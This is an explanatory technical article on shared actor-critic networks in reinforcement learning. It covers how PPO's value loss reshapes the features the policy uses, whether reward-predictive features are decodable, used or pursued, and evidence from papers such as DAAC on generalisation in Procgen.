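# Shared actor-critic networks and reward-predictive features inside the policy

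## What are the actor, the critic and the network they share?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. Actor-critic methods, a large family of these algorithms, train an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward is still to come. In many actor-critic agents, the actor and the critic share layers of one neural network, so training the critic to reduce its prediction errors also changes layers that the actor uses.

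### A game agent and its parts

Suppose an agent plays a platform game in which a character runs through a level, jumps over saws and finishes by touching a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and hitting a saw ends the level. At each step the agent receives a picture of the screen, called the observation, and picks left, right or jump.

The actor, or *policy*, turns the observation into a probability for each action. For a screen with a saw just ahead, it might give 5% to left, 25% to right and 70% to jump. The program picks one action at random according to these probabilities and sends it to the game.

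The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a coin 50 steps away adds about 0.61 to the return, and a coin 20 steps away adds about 0.82.

*Value* is the average return to expect from a state $s$ if the agent keeps following its current policy $\pi$:

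$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

The same screen has a high value under a skilled policy and a low one under a policy that keeps running into saws. The critic, or value function, is a learned estimate of this value. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the critic as a measuring instrument and warns against thinking of it as a second agent. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, the critic produces a single number per state. That number does not rank the actions, so a value of 0.60 for the current screen does not show whether jumping is better than waiting.

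For comparing actions the algorithm needs the *advantage*, i.e. how much better an action is than the critic's prediction for that state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Raw returns are a poor guide to credit, since an agent standing next to the coin will get a high return almost whatever it does. Subtracting the prediction removes that part. Bista points out the price: the learning signal becomes less noisy but also biased, and a critic with systematic errors can push the actor towards the wrong behaviour quite efficiently.

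The layers that turn the picture into features form the *torso*, and each small output layer on top is a *head*. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) describes the standard PPO network for Atari video games. Its torso has three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by a layer of 512 units. The policy head and the value head are each one linear layer, with one output per action for the policy and a single output for the value. The value head has only 513 adjustable numbers, compared with about 1.7 million in the torso.

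### One torso or two

In a *shared network* the policy head and the value head sit on the same torso, and both losses train it. An agent with *separate networks* has a full torso for the actor and another for the critic, with no weights in common. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, write the difference compactly. If $\phi$ is the torso, $f$ the policy head and $v$ the value head, then

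$$\text{shared:}\quad \pi = f \circ \phi, \quad V = v \circ \phi \qquad\qquad \text{separate:}\quad \pi = f \circ \phi_A, \quad V = v \circ \phi_C$$

Both layouts are used in practice. The official PPO code shares the torso by default, including on Atari, and switches to separate networks for simulated robot control. The usual reason for sharing is to save computation, because one pass through the torso serves both heads. In Stable-Baselines3, an open-source library of reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO agents also share the convolutional layers when the observation is an image, according to the library's *Policy Networks*. When the observation is a short list of numbers, the actor and the critic each have their own two layers of 64 units and share no trained layers. Users can turn sharing off with one setting.

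Recent work shows the same split. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) describes a shared representation as typical of actor-critic agents, but trains separate networks so that the policy can carry over to new tasks. *T1* (2026), which trains a language model to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, uses an actor and a separate critic, each with 122 billion parameters, which take turns on the same hardware.

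### One observation while the agent acts

In a shared network, the torso converts the screen with the saw ahead into 512 features. The policy head turns these into the probabilities 5%, 25% and 70%, and the program draws "jump" from them. The value head computes 0.60 from the same 512 features. During training the program stores this number for later, but the draw does not depend on it.

With separate networks, the picture goes into both torsos. The actor's torso and policy head produce the probabilities, and the critic's torso and value head produce the value of 0.60, which the program again only stores. After training, the program doesn't need the critic's output in either layout.

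In Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.policies*, the function that returns an action for an observation runs the feature layers, the actor's own layers and the action head, but not the value layer. A separate function, used to collect training data, runs both heads but still samples the action from the policy's output alone.

### The same observation while the agent learns

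PPO alternates between playing and learning. In the Atari version that ICLR Blog Track rebuilt, eight copies of the game run for 128 steps each, which gives 1,024 stored steps. The algorithm goes through these steps four times, in four batches per pass, so it updates the weights 16 times before it plays again.

Before the first update it estimates an advantage for every stored step. The building block is the critic's one-step surprise:

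$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Say the jump cleared the saw, and the critic's value for the next screen was 0.75. No reward arrived, so $\delta_t = 0 + 0.99 \times 0.75 - 0.60 \approx 0.14$. Jumping turned out better than the critic predicted. PPO normally adds the surprises of later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ per step ($\lambda$ is often 0.95). If those later surprises are zero, the advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$ stays at 0.14.

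The algorithm then lowers a combined loss. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, state it as an objective to maximize; with the signs reversed, as programmers usually code it, it reads

$$L = -L^{\text{CLIP}} + c_1 L^{\text{VF}} - c_2 S$$

The policy term is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

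where $\rho_t$ is the probability that the policy now gives to the stored action, divided by the probability it gave when it took that action. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The clipping removes the incentive for large moves. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of the jump above 84% (1.2 times the original 70%) brings no further gain.

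The value term $L^{\text{VF}}$, or *value loss*, is the squared error $(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}})^2$, averaged over the batch. In the official code, the target is the stored value plus the advantage, which here is 0.60 + 0.14 = 0.74. The surprise of 0.14 therefore makes the jump more probable through the policy term and raises the prediction for this screen from 0.60 towards 0.74 through the value term.

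The last term, $S$, is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions. Rewarding entropy keeps the agent from settling on one action too early. On Atari, Schulman and colleagues set $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0.01$.

The two layouts differ in which weights each term can change:

| Term | Shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy term | policy head and the common torso | policy head and the actor's torso |
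| Value loss | value head and the common torso | value head and the critic's torso |
| Entropy bonus | policy head and the common torso | policy head and the actor's torso |

In the shared network, the torso receives the sum of all three gradients, and $c_1$ sets the weight of the value loss relative to the policy objective. The value loss therefore changes the features the policy head takes as input. This doesn't happen when the policy and value function have separate networks. Schulman and colleagues used separate networks in their robot-control experiments and note that $c_1$ is irrelevant there.

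Even when the networks are separate, the critic affects the actor because its predictions are used to compute the advantages. The policy term should treat these advantages as fixed numbers, so Bista stresses that it needs a *stop-gradient* on the advantage, an instruction that keeps a loss from changing the layers below a chosen point. Without it, the policy term would start to train the critic, and the predictions meant to reduce noise would become part of what the actor optimizes. When the networks are shared, the critic also influences the actor through their common weights.

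The official code also links the policy and the critic in a minor way, by scaling down their gradients together whenever their joint size exceeds 0.5. A large error in the critic can therefore shrink the policy's gradient for that batch, even with separate networks, but it cannot change the gradient's direction.

### Deleting the value head

Standard PPO does not use the value head to choose actions, so an engineer can delete it after training without changing the agent's features or action probabilities on any screen. In the Atari network, this removes 513 parameters and leaves the 1.7 million in the torso as they were, including any changes the value loss made to them during training. Preventing those changes would mean keeping the value loss out of the torso from the first update, e.g. with a stop-gradient just below the value head.

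People normally discard the critic after training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, observe that most people who train language models with PPO deploy only the policy and often do not save the critic. Yang, Mishani and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models*, describe the same practice in robotics.

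Both papers argue against the habit, and their systems are exceptions to the rule. Liu and colleagues add a tree search to a language model already trained with PPO. Before each word fragment, the search tries possible continuations, scores the partial texts with the critic, and favours the branches that score well. When the task was to continue a text with a chosen sentiment, this raised the success rate over ordinary sampling from the same policy by 34 percentage points for positive sentiment and 26 for negative. The critic's scores alone were probably not enough, since using them to pick the best of 50 finished texts helped little or not at all. Yang and colleagues use a different actor-critic algorithm to control a robot arm in a similar way. The actor proposes movements and the critic ranks them for a planner. The Go program AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero also use both a policy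 and value estimates in their search. In all these systems the critic's output helps to select the action, so removing it would change what the agent does. The value head is disposable in agents that act straight from the policy.

### Decodable, used and pursued

What remains in the torso could affect the agent's behaviour in several ways, and it is easy to confuse a weak claim about its influence with a strong one. An everyday example helps distinguish them.

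A waiter who lives partly on tips notices that a table has six guests, good coats and a second bottle of wine. A colleague who knew what he had noticed could predict the tip, so the tip is *decodable*, even if the waiter treats every table alike. If he visits this table more often than the others, and would visit it less if he had missed the wine, he has *used* information that predicts the tip. He may still not be thinking of money, since people who drink more wine need more pouring. He *pursues* the tip only if he goes to the table because he expects a good tip. If the restaurant began to pool all tips and his extra visits stopped, that would be some evidence that he had been pursuing them.

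For a neural network the claims are as follows:

- **Decodable:** someone can read future reward from the policy's activations. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small model that learns to predict a quantity from a network's activations. An activation from which future reward can be predicted is a *reward-predictive feature*.
- **Used:** the policy's choices depend on that information. If a researcher alters the feature and leaves everything else alone, the action probabilities change.
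- **Pursued:** the policy chooses actions because they lead to predicted reward.

A policy that pursues reward must use information about reward, and that information must be decodable from the network. But information can be decodable without being used, and the policy can use it without pursuing reward. In the platform game, for example, a feature that detects a saw ahead predicts a lower return and also makes a jump more likely. The feature is decodable and the policy uses it, but the policy could respond to saws this way without representing reward at all.

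When the actor and critic share a torso, training the critic also trains that torso to predict reward. Does the policy use that prediction to choose actions, or only contain it? Would an actor with a separate torso be any different? If the policy does use the prediction, is that a reason to describe the agent as motivated by reward?

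## How does the value loss change the features the policy acts on?

If a shared network has a linear torso, we can calculate exactly how much one step on the value loss changes its action probabilities. The change depends on how the policy and value heads weight the same features.

### The gradient from each loss

Let the observation be a vector $x$ and the torso a single matrix $W$, so that the features are $h = Wx$. The policy head has a vector $u_a$ for each action, and the action's score, or *logit*, is $u_a \cdot h$. With two actions, Left and Right, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits:

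$$z = (u_R - u_L)\cdot h, \qquad \pi(\text{Right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The value head has one vector $v$ and predicts $V = v \cdot h$. For a return $G$, take the value loss to be $\tfrac12 (V-G)^2$, where the ½ only removes a factor of 2 from the gradient. With a value coefficient $c$ (the $c_1$ of the PPO loss), the chain rule gives the gradient for the torso:

$$\nabla_W \left[\tfrac{c}{2}(V-G)^2\right] = c\,(V-G)\,v\,x^\top$$

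For the policy term, suppose the agent took action $a$ and estimated its advantage as $\hat{A}$. At the first update on a new batch, when clipping plays no part yet, the gradient of the policy loss is

$$-\hat{A}\,(u_a - \bar{u})\,x^\top, \qquad \bar{u} = \sum_b \pi(b)\,u_b$$

Both gradients consist of an error signal, a direction in feature space and the input. The value loss moves the features along $v$, while the policy loss moves them along the difference between the chosen action's vector and the average action vector.

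Now take one gradient step on the value loss alone, with learning rate $\eta$, and keep both heads fixed. The matrix changes by $-\eta c (V-G) v x^\top$, so the features for this observation change by $-\eta c (V-G)\|x\|^2 v$, and the logit gap changes by

$$\Delta z = -\eta\, c\,(V-G)\,\|x\|^2\,(u_R-u_L)\cdot v$$

This formula doesn't include the advantage or the action the agent took. If the critic's prediction was too low, the features move along $v$, and the sign of $(u_R-u_L)\cdot v$ determines which action the policy shifts towards. If this product is zero, the value step changes the features but not the action probabilities.

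*After Cooperation Is Learned* (Hao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) derives the general version for deep networks. Backpropagating the value loss into the torso adds a step of $-\eta c \nabla L_V$ to the torso's weights. To a first approximation, this step changes an aspect of behaviour only to the extent that it points along the gradient of that behaviour.

### A worked example

Take $x = (1,1)$ and let $W$ be the identity matrix, so $h = (1,1)$. Set $u_L = (0,0)$ and $u_R = (1,-1)$, so the first feature makes going right more likely and the second makes it less likely. The gap is zero, so each action has probability 0.5. The value head $v = (0.5, 0)$ uses only the first feature and predicts $V = 0.5$. Let the actual return be $G = 1.5$, and set $c = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$.

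The critic's prediction is too low by 1. The value step adds 0.05 to both entries in the first row of $W$ and leaves the second row unchanged. This changes $h$ from $(1,1)$ to $(1.1, 1)$ and raises the prediction from 0.50 to 0.55. It also creates a logit gap of 0.1, which raises the probability of Right from 0.500 to 0.525, although the policy received no advantage signal.

If the value head is $(0.5, 0.5)$ instead, the critic starts at $V = 1$ and the step enlarges both features equally, so their effects on the gap cancel. If the actor and critic have separate networks, the step changes only the critic's matrix, so the actor's probabilities stay the same.

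| Network | Value head $v$ | Actor's features after the step | Probability of Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | (0.5, 0) | (1.1, 1) | 0.500 → 0.525 |
| Shared | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.05, 1.05) | 0.500 → 0.500 |
| Separate | either | (1, 1) | 0.500 → 0.500 |

The policy term also changes the gap. If the agent, with the first value head, had gone left before getting the return of 1.5, left would have an advantage of 1. The policy term would lower the gap by about 0.4, half through the torso and half through the policy head, while the value loss would still raise it by 0.1. If the agent had gone right, the policy term would raise the gap by 0.4 and the value loss would again raise it by 0.1. When both actions always lead to 1.5 and the agent picks them equally often, the policy term's changes cancel on average, but the value loss still pushes the policy towards right, even though nothing in the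 data favours that action.

This push fades as the critic's prediction approaches the return, and if Right turns out to be worse, the policy term will push the other way. But PPO's clipping doesn't prevent the push, because clipping applies only to the policy term. For this sort of reason, the 2024 paper *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* advises against giving the critic extra updates on a shared torso, since they would influence the actor unpredictably.

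The step can also change the probability of Right for observations that were not in the batch. For another observation $x'$, the formula has $x \cdot x'$ in place of $\|x\|^2$. For $x' = (1,0)$, the probability rises from 0.731 to 0.741. For $x' = (1,-1)$, it does not change because $x \cdot x' = 0$.

### How the policy head learns from enlarged features

The value loss also has a slower effect, which works through the policy head's own learning. The gradient of the policy loss for the chosen action's vector is

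$$\nabla_{u_a} = -\hat{A}\,(1-\pi(a))\,h$$

A policy update changes the weight on each feature in proportion to that feature's value in $h$. Before the value step in the example, the update changed both weights by the same amount. After the step, $h = (1.1, 1)$, so the update changes the first feature's weight by 10% more than the second's.

Over many updates the difference can become large. If the value loss eventually doubles a feature on every screen, each policy update changes the feature's weight by twice as much. That weight also multiplies a feature twice as large, so the feature's influence on the logits grows four times as fast.

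The policy head still learns to rely on a feature only if the feature helps distinguish better actions from worse ones. If a feature is large both when Left turns out better and when Right does, the updates to its weight point in opposite directions and roughly cancel. A feature that tracks the distance to the coin could therefore become prominent because the critic uses it to predict value, yet get little weight in the policy head. Value training makes some features quicker for the policy to learn from, but the advantages determine whether the policy learns to use them and whether they raise or lower an action's probability.

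### Why value gradients are usually less noisy

Every stored step gives the critic a target. If the critic's predictions are too low for a kind of screen, most steps from such screens push them up, whatever the agent did there. The policy term uses one sampled action per step, with an advantage that may be positive or negative. In the case where both actions lead to 1.5, each policy push has a size of 0.4, but the pushes average to zero. Each value push has a size of only 0.1, but the average is also 0.1 because the pushes all go in the same direction.

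Aitchison and Sweetser (2022), in *DNA*, measured this difference on three Atari games. They used the *noise scale*, which compares the random variation in a gradient with the true gradient:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G_{\text{true}}|^2}}$$

Here $G_{\text{true}}$ is the gradient with unlimited data and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of single-sample gradients around it. At the end of training, $\sigma$ was 220.5 for the policy and 17.5 for the value function, so the policy's was 12.6 times as large. The policy's noise fell by about half during training, while the value function's noise stayed constant.

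Averaging over a batch of $B$ independent samples divides the noise by $\sqrt{B}$. With the standard Atari batch of 256 steps, the noise would be about 14 times as large as the signal in the policy gradient, and about as large as the signal in the value gradient. So in a single update of a shared torso, the critic's gradient may point in a fairly reliable direction and the actor's in a mostly random one, even when the two gradients are the same size.

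Aitchison and Sweetser took these measurements on separate networks, so the numbers describe the two learning tasks but not how they interact in a shared torso. To study that interaction, they trained a network to fit two unrelated curves at once and added increasing amounts of noise to the first. With enough noise, the network with shared layers also got worse at the second curve, while two independent networks did not. The effect disappeared when they used shallower networks. In an actor-critic agent, this kind of interference would mean that the noisy policy gradient makes the critic's predictions worse, which is the reverse of the worked example.

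In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on policy-gradient noise for tasks with a single bounded reward at the end. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. They also measured more noise in longer episodes of two simulated control tasks. Using the critic's predictions reduces the noise, but errors in those predictions can bias the average gradient, and a larger batch doesn't correct the bias.

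Many value targets can still carry little information. When a language model gets one reward at the end of a response and later rewards are not discounted, every position in the response can have the same target. Positions with similar features then contribute nearly the same gradient. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026), critics trained with the value loss at every position gave rather flat predictions that missed changes in the expected reward within a response. Critics trained at only a few well-separated positions tracked those changes better.

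### The value coefficient and the scale of rewards

The coefficient $c$ multiplies the direct shift in the logits, so doubling $c$ doubles that shift in the worked example. The scale of the rewards has a similar effect. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the best policy, but it raises the return in the example to 15, so a critic that still predicts 0.5 is wrong by 14.5. One value step then creates a gap of 1.45 between the two logits and raises the probability of Right from 0.50 to 0.81.

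Multiplying the rewards by ten barely changes the policy term in many PPO programs, because they rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. The value loss therefore has more influence on the torso relative to the policy loss. This influence can grow further once the critic has adapted, since a value head that predicts returns ten times larger tends to have larger weights, and these weights also multiply the gradient that reaches the torso. If the errors and weights are both ten times larger, the value gradient on the torso is a hundred times larger. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026), which trains a PPO agent with shared layers, notes that anyone who rescales the rewards also needs to adjust the loss coefficients.

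Hao and colleagues measured both gradients on a shared torso:

| Reward scale | Size of policy gradient | Size of value gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.158 | 0.220 |
| 1 | 0.153 | 1.850 |
| 4 | 0.151 | 8.510 |

A sixteenfold increase in reward made the value gradient 39 times larger and left the policy gradient almost unchanged. The clipping factors Hao and colleagues report imply that these gradient sizes exclude the value coefficient of 0.5. With the coefficient included, the value gradient was slightly smaller than the policy gradient at the smallest reward scale, about 6 times as large at the normal scale, and about 28 times as large at the largest.

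A smaller weight on the critic isn't always better. *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models* (2024) describes a network that learns from stored data and shares parameters between policy and critic. Lowering the policy-loss weight, which gives the critic more relative weight, raised its success rate on a simulated block-stacking task from 22% at a weight of 1.0 to 29% at 0.1, 76% at 0.01 and 83% at 0.005. These results don't establish how much of the gain came from better features rather than a better critic, but they suggest that a poor balance between the two losses can ruin an agent that otherwise works. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) had already listed this balance as an unsolved problem of shared networks.

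### When the two losses interfere

Two losses conflict on a batch when their gradients for the shared weights have a negative inner product, so that a small step on one loss makes the other worse. In the linear model, if the advantage is simply $G - V$, the inner product for a single observation is

$$c\,\hat{A}^2\,\|x\|^2\,(u_a-\bar{u})\cdot v$$

With the first value head of the worked example, this is positive when the agent went right and negative when it went left, so the same two heads can agree on one step and conflict on the next. The relative size of their effects on the shared features also matters. Bista warns that if the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy, and that if the actor's loss dominates, the critic can remain inaccurate.

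*A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a conflict in agents that control simulated robots. The agents used TD3, an actor-critic algorithm whose critic scores actions as well as states. When both losses trained one shared transformer, the gradients kept growing to extreme sizes and performance collapsed. Training was stable when the actor and critic had separate transformers, and when they shared one that the critic's gradients could not reach. Kachaev and colleagues attribute the collapse to opposing gradients, but they measured the size of the gradients and not the angle between them, so the critic's gradient may have been harmful just because it was so large.

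Hao and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour more directly. They took pairs of agents that had already learned to cooperate in a small production and exchange game and kept training them with rewards at different scales. At the largest scale, cooperation broke down in 60 of 60 runs when the value loss could change the torso, and in 4 of 60 when they kept the critic but blocked its gradient into the torso. At the smallest scale, cooperation broke down in 2 runs with the gradient and 3 without it. The agents started from the same weights and faced the same strategic choices at every scale, so the value gradient in the torso probably caused most of the difference.

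Interference can also be useful. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) tracked the *rank* of the policy's features in PPO agents, which is the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of their variation. Sharing the torso lowered the rank. In the linear model, the value loss moves the features of every screen along the same direction $v$ when the value head is fixed, which may be one reason for the lower rank.

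In the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent, the rank of the shared features settled at a low but workable level, and the shared agents avoided the performance collapses that some agents with separate networks suffered. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the rank fell so far that the policy failed. To check whether rare rewards were responsible, Moalla and colleagues hid each reward in Phoenix with a probability of 90%, and sharing went from helpful to harmful. Even though the value loss applies at every step, it apparently helps the torso little when most of its targets carry no information about reward.

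### What the linear model leaves out

In a deep torso, the features depend on many layers of weights $\theta$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to $\theta$, a small value step changes the logit gap by approximately

$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\, c\,(V-G)\,(u_R-u_L)^\top J J^\top v$$

For the linear torso, $JJ^\top$ is $\|x\|^2$ times the identity matrix, which recovers the earlier formula. In a deep network, $JJ^\top$ usually mixes the features because they share weights in lower layers. A value step can then change the policy even if $(u_R-u_L)\cdot v$ is zero, so comparing the two heads' weights is not enough to rule out an effect.

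The heads also change during training. In the worked example, an ordinary update would change the value head from $(0.5, 0)$ to $(0.6, 0.1)$. The critic would then use the second feature, so its next gradient would change that feature too.

The optimizer also affects how quickly a larger feature gains influence over the policy. Most PPO programs use Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. If a feature is consistently twice as large, Adam cancels most of the resulting speedup in the policy head's weight changes, so the feature's influence grows about twice as fast instead of four times as fast. Clipping, which limits the joint size of all gradients, can also greatly shrink the policy's gradient. Hao and colleagues found that, at the largest reward scale, it reduced the policy's gradient to about 1% of its size before clipping, whether or not the value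 loss could reach the torso.

These details can change the outcome. With plain gradient descent and no such limit, no run of the exchange game lost cooperation, even at the largest reward scale. In a second game, about sharing the work of cleaning a river, plain gradient descent led to breakdowns only when the value loss could change the torso and the reward scale was at its largest (11 of 20 runs). With Adam, every run of this game broke down, including the runs without a critic.

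## Why does predicting reward need features that choosing actions does not?

The critic has to predict how much reward is still to come, while the actor only has to pick the action that will bring the most. Some facts about a screen change the prediction a lot without changing the best action. In a shared network, the value loss trains the torso to represent those facts too.

### State value cannot rank the actions

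Suppose that on one screen, going right has an expected return of 5 and going left has one of 4. On another screen, a bonus of 100 is about to arrive whatever the agent does, so the same actions are worth 105 and 104. The critic's predictions for the two screens should differ by 100, but going right is better by 1 on both.

A softmax policy treats the two screens alike. It turns action scores $q_a$ into probabilities

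$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{q_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{q_b/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the policy favours high scores. Adding the same number $c$ to every score multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by $e^{c/\tau}$, which cancels. At $\tau = 1$, the scores (5, 4) and (105, 104) both give probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. A critic that missed the bonus would be wrong by 100, but an actor that missed it would lose nothing.

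The values of the *next* screens are more useful for choosing an action than the value of the current screen, which is the same for every action. An action's expected return is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the screen it leads to, so an agent that could predict the next screens could use their values to rank its actions. Tree search uses a critic in this way. A standard PPO actor has no built-in way to predict the next screens.

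### What the action probabilities reveal

For one class of policies we can work out exactly what the probabilities reveal about value. A policy is *soft-optimal* if it maximizes the expected return plus a bonus of $\tau$ times its entropy at every step. In a single state $s$, it has to maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) - \tau \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$$

with probabilities that sum to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, so $Q(s,a) - \tau \log \pi(a|s)$ has to be the same for all actions. Averaging it over the actions gives back the quantity being maximized, which is the state's value with the entropy bonus included. Writing $V(s)$ for this value and rearranging gives

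$$\log \pi(a|s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}, \qquad V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$$

In the example, $V$ is 5.313 for the first screen and 105.313 for the other. The log-probability of going right is $-0.313$ on both.

The numerator is the advantage, so Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, describe such a policy as an exponentiated advantage function. Given $\tau$, one can compute every advantage from the probabilities. But $V(s)$ cancels when two actions in a state are compared, so the probabilities determine the action values only up to a constant in each state.

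Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this constant really is free. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward function then makes that policy soft-optimal with $v$ as its value:

$$r(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a]$$

The policy has too few independent numbers to determine the reward function. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The $n$ missing numbers are the state values. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates this result, again leaving a function of the state undetermined.

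The theorem assumes that the rewards are unknown. Someone who knew the game's rules and rewards could calculate the value of any policy. Cao and colleagues also show that the optimal policies for two different discount factors can be enough to recover the rewards up to a constant. The theorem concerns only the policy's output. A network could compute full action values internally, and the softmax would then remove the part common to all actions, so we can't conclude that the features contain no state value. PPO's policies are not exactly soft-optimal, but the softmax cancels the common part for them too.

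In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) trained a network with separate outputs for value and advantage on the Atari racing game Enduro, then mapped which pixels affected each output. The value output was sensitive to the road, to the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score. The advantage output, which is all the program needs to choose its actions, was hardly sensitive to the picture until a car was immediately in front. These maps cover only a couple of moments in one game, but they match the theory, since traffic on the horizon affects the expected score long before it affects the steering.

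An actor can therefore have the easier learning problem. *Approximating a Policy Can be Easier Than Approximating a Value Function* (Anderson, 2000) distinguishes values that rank the actions correctly from values that are accurate.

### Two levels of Ninja

In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue that this difference makes shared networks overfit. Their example compares two levels of Ninja, a game with randomly generated levels from the Procgen benchmark. The character, the bombs and the platform start in equivalent positions, and only the background and wall colours differ. The correct move in both levels is to go right, because the goal is always on that side. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50.

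Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and the discount factor is 0.999, so the two opening screens are worth

$$10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51$$

The opening screen doesn't show how long the level is. But the agent trains on only 200 levels, so the critic can learn that a black background goes with the higher value and a blue one with the lower. This lowers the value loss on the training levels but doesn't help on new ones. Garcin and colleagues make a similar argument with an assembly line example, then measure the information in each network's features.

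The gap of 0.25 is small, and recognizing a level probably helps the critic more by indicating how difficult the level is. PPO's average score on the training levels is 7.3 out of 10, so it reaches the goal in about 73% of episodes. A level where it usually fails has a much lower value than either of these two.

With a shared torso, the policy head can also use the background features that the critic needs. Among 200 levels, some backgrounds will coincide by chance with places where jumping worked well. If the value loss has made those background features large, the policy head can quickly learn to rely on them, which fails in a new level.

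The evidence that the critic memorizes levels is fairly good. Raileanu and Fergus found that a PPO agent trained on 200 levels predicted values that rose almost linearly during a Ninja episode, as if they were based on the number of steps remaining. The values predicted by an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not rise this way. Predictions for opening screens also varied less between levels when the agent had trained on more levels.

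Showing that this memorization hurts the policy is harder. In most games, agents with a higher value loss at the end of training did better on unseen levels, but these agents had also trained on different numbers of levels, from 200 to 10,000. More levels make values harder to memorize and also give the policy more varied practice, so this correlation could appear even if value features did not harm the policy.

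### An advantage head in place of a value head

Giving the actor its own network and changing nothing else works badly on Procgen, as *Phasic Policy Gradient* had found, because the policy's own gradient is too noisy to train a good torso. Raileanu and Fergus therefore looked for another quantity that the actor's torso could learn to predict. Their algorithm DAAC (Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic) uses two networks. One predicts value. The other has a policy head and an *advantage head*, which predicts the advantage of the action taken, and it maximizes

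$$J = J_\pi + \alpha_s S - \alpha_a L_A$$

The first two terms are PPO's clipped policy objective and its entropy bonus. $L_A$ is the average squared difference between the advantage head's prediction and the advantage estimate computed with the value network. The weight $\alpha_a$ was 0.25. The networks are separate, so they can also train at different rates. The value network was trained for nine passes over each batch and the policy network for one.

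Advantages depend much less on the length of the level than values do. Suppose the agent waits for one step at the start of each Ninja level and then plays as before. The delay multiplies the return by 0.999, so waiting has an advantage of about −0.0098 in the short level and −0.0095 in the long one. The values differ by 0.25 and the advantages by 0.00025, so a network trained to predict the advantage gains very little accuracy from distinguishing the two levels.

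A second version, IDAAC (the I stands for "invariant"), also tries to remove information about the time left. A small extra network, the discriminator, receives the policy features of two screens from the same episode and learns to tell which came first. The policy's torso trains against it, with the loss

$$L_E = -\tfrac12 \log D - \tfrac12 \log(1-D)$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the first screen came earlier. This loss is lowest at $D = 0.5$, when the discriminator can only guess.

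All the agents trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each game. The average scores, with PPO as 100, were:

| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (shared network) | 100 | 100 |
| Phasic Policy Gradient | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Phasic Policy Gradient, which still trains its policy network to predict value in a separate phase, did best on the training levels but worse than DAAC on unseen ones. We would expect this if value prediction helps an agent learn the levels it has seen but makes its skills less general. Adding the adversary to DAAC raised scores on unseen levels by only 1.4 points, while scores varied by about 6 points between runs, so most of the benefit came from DAAC itself.

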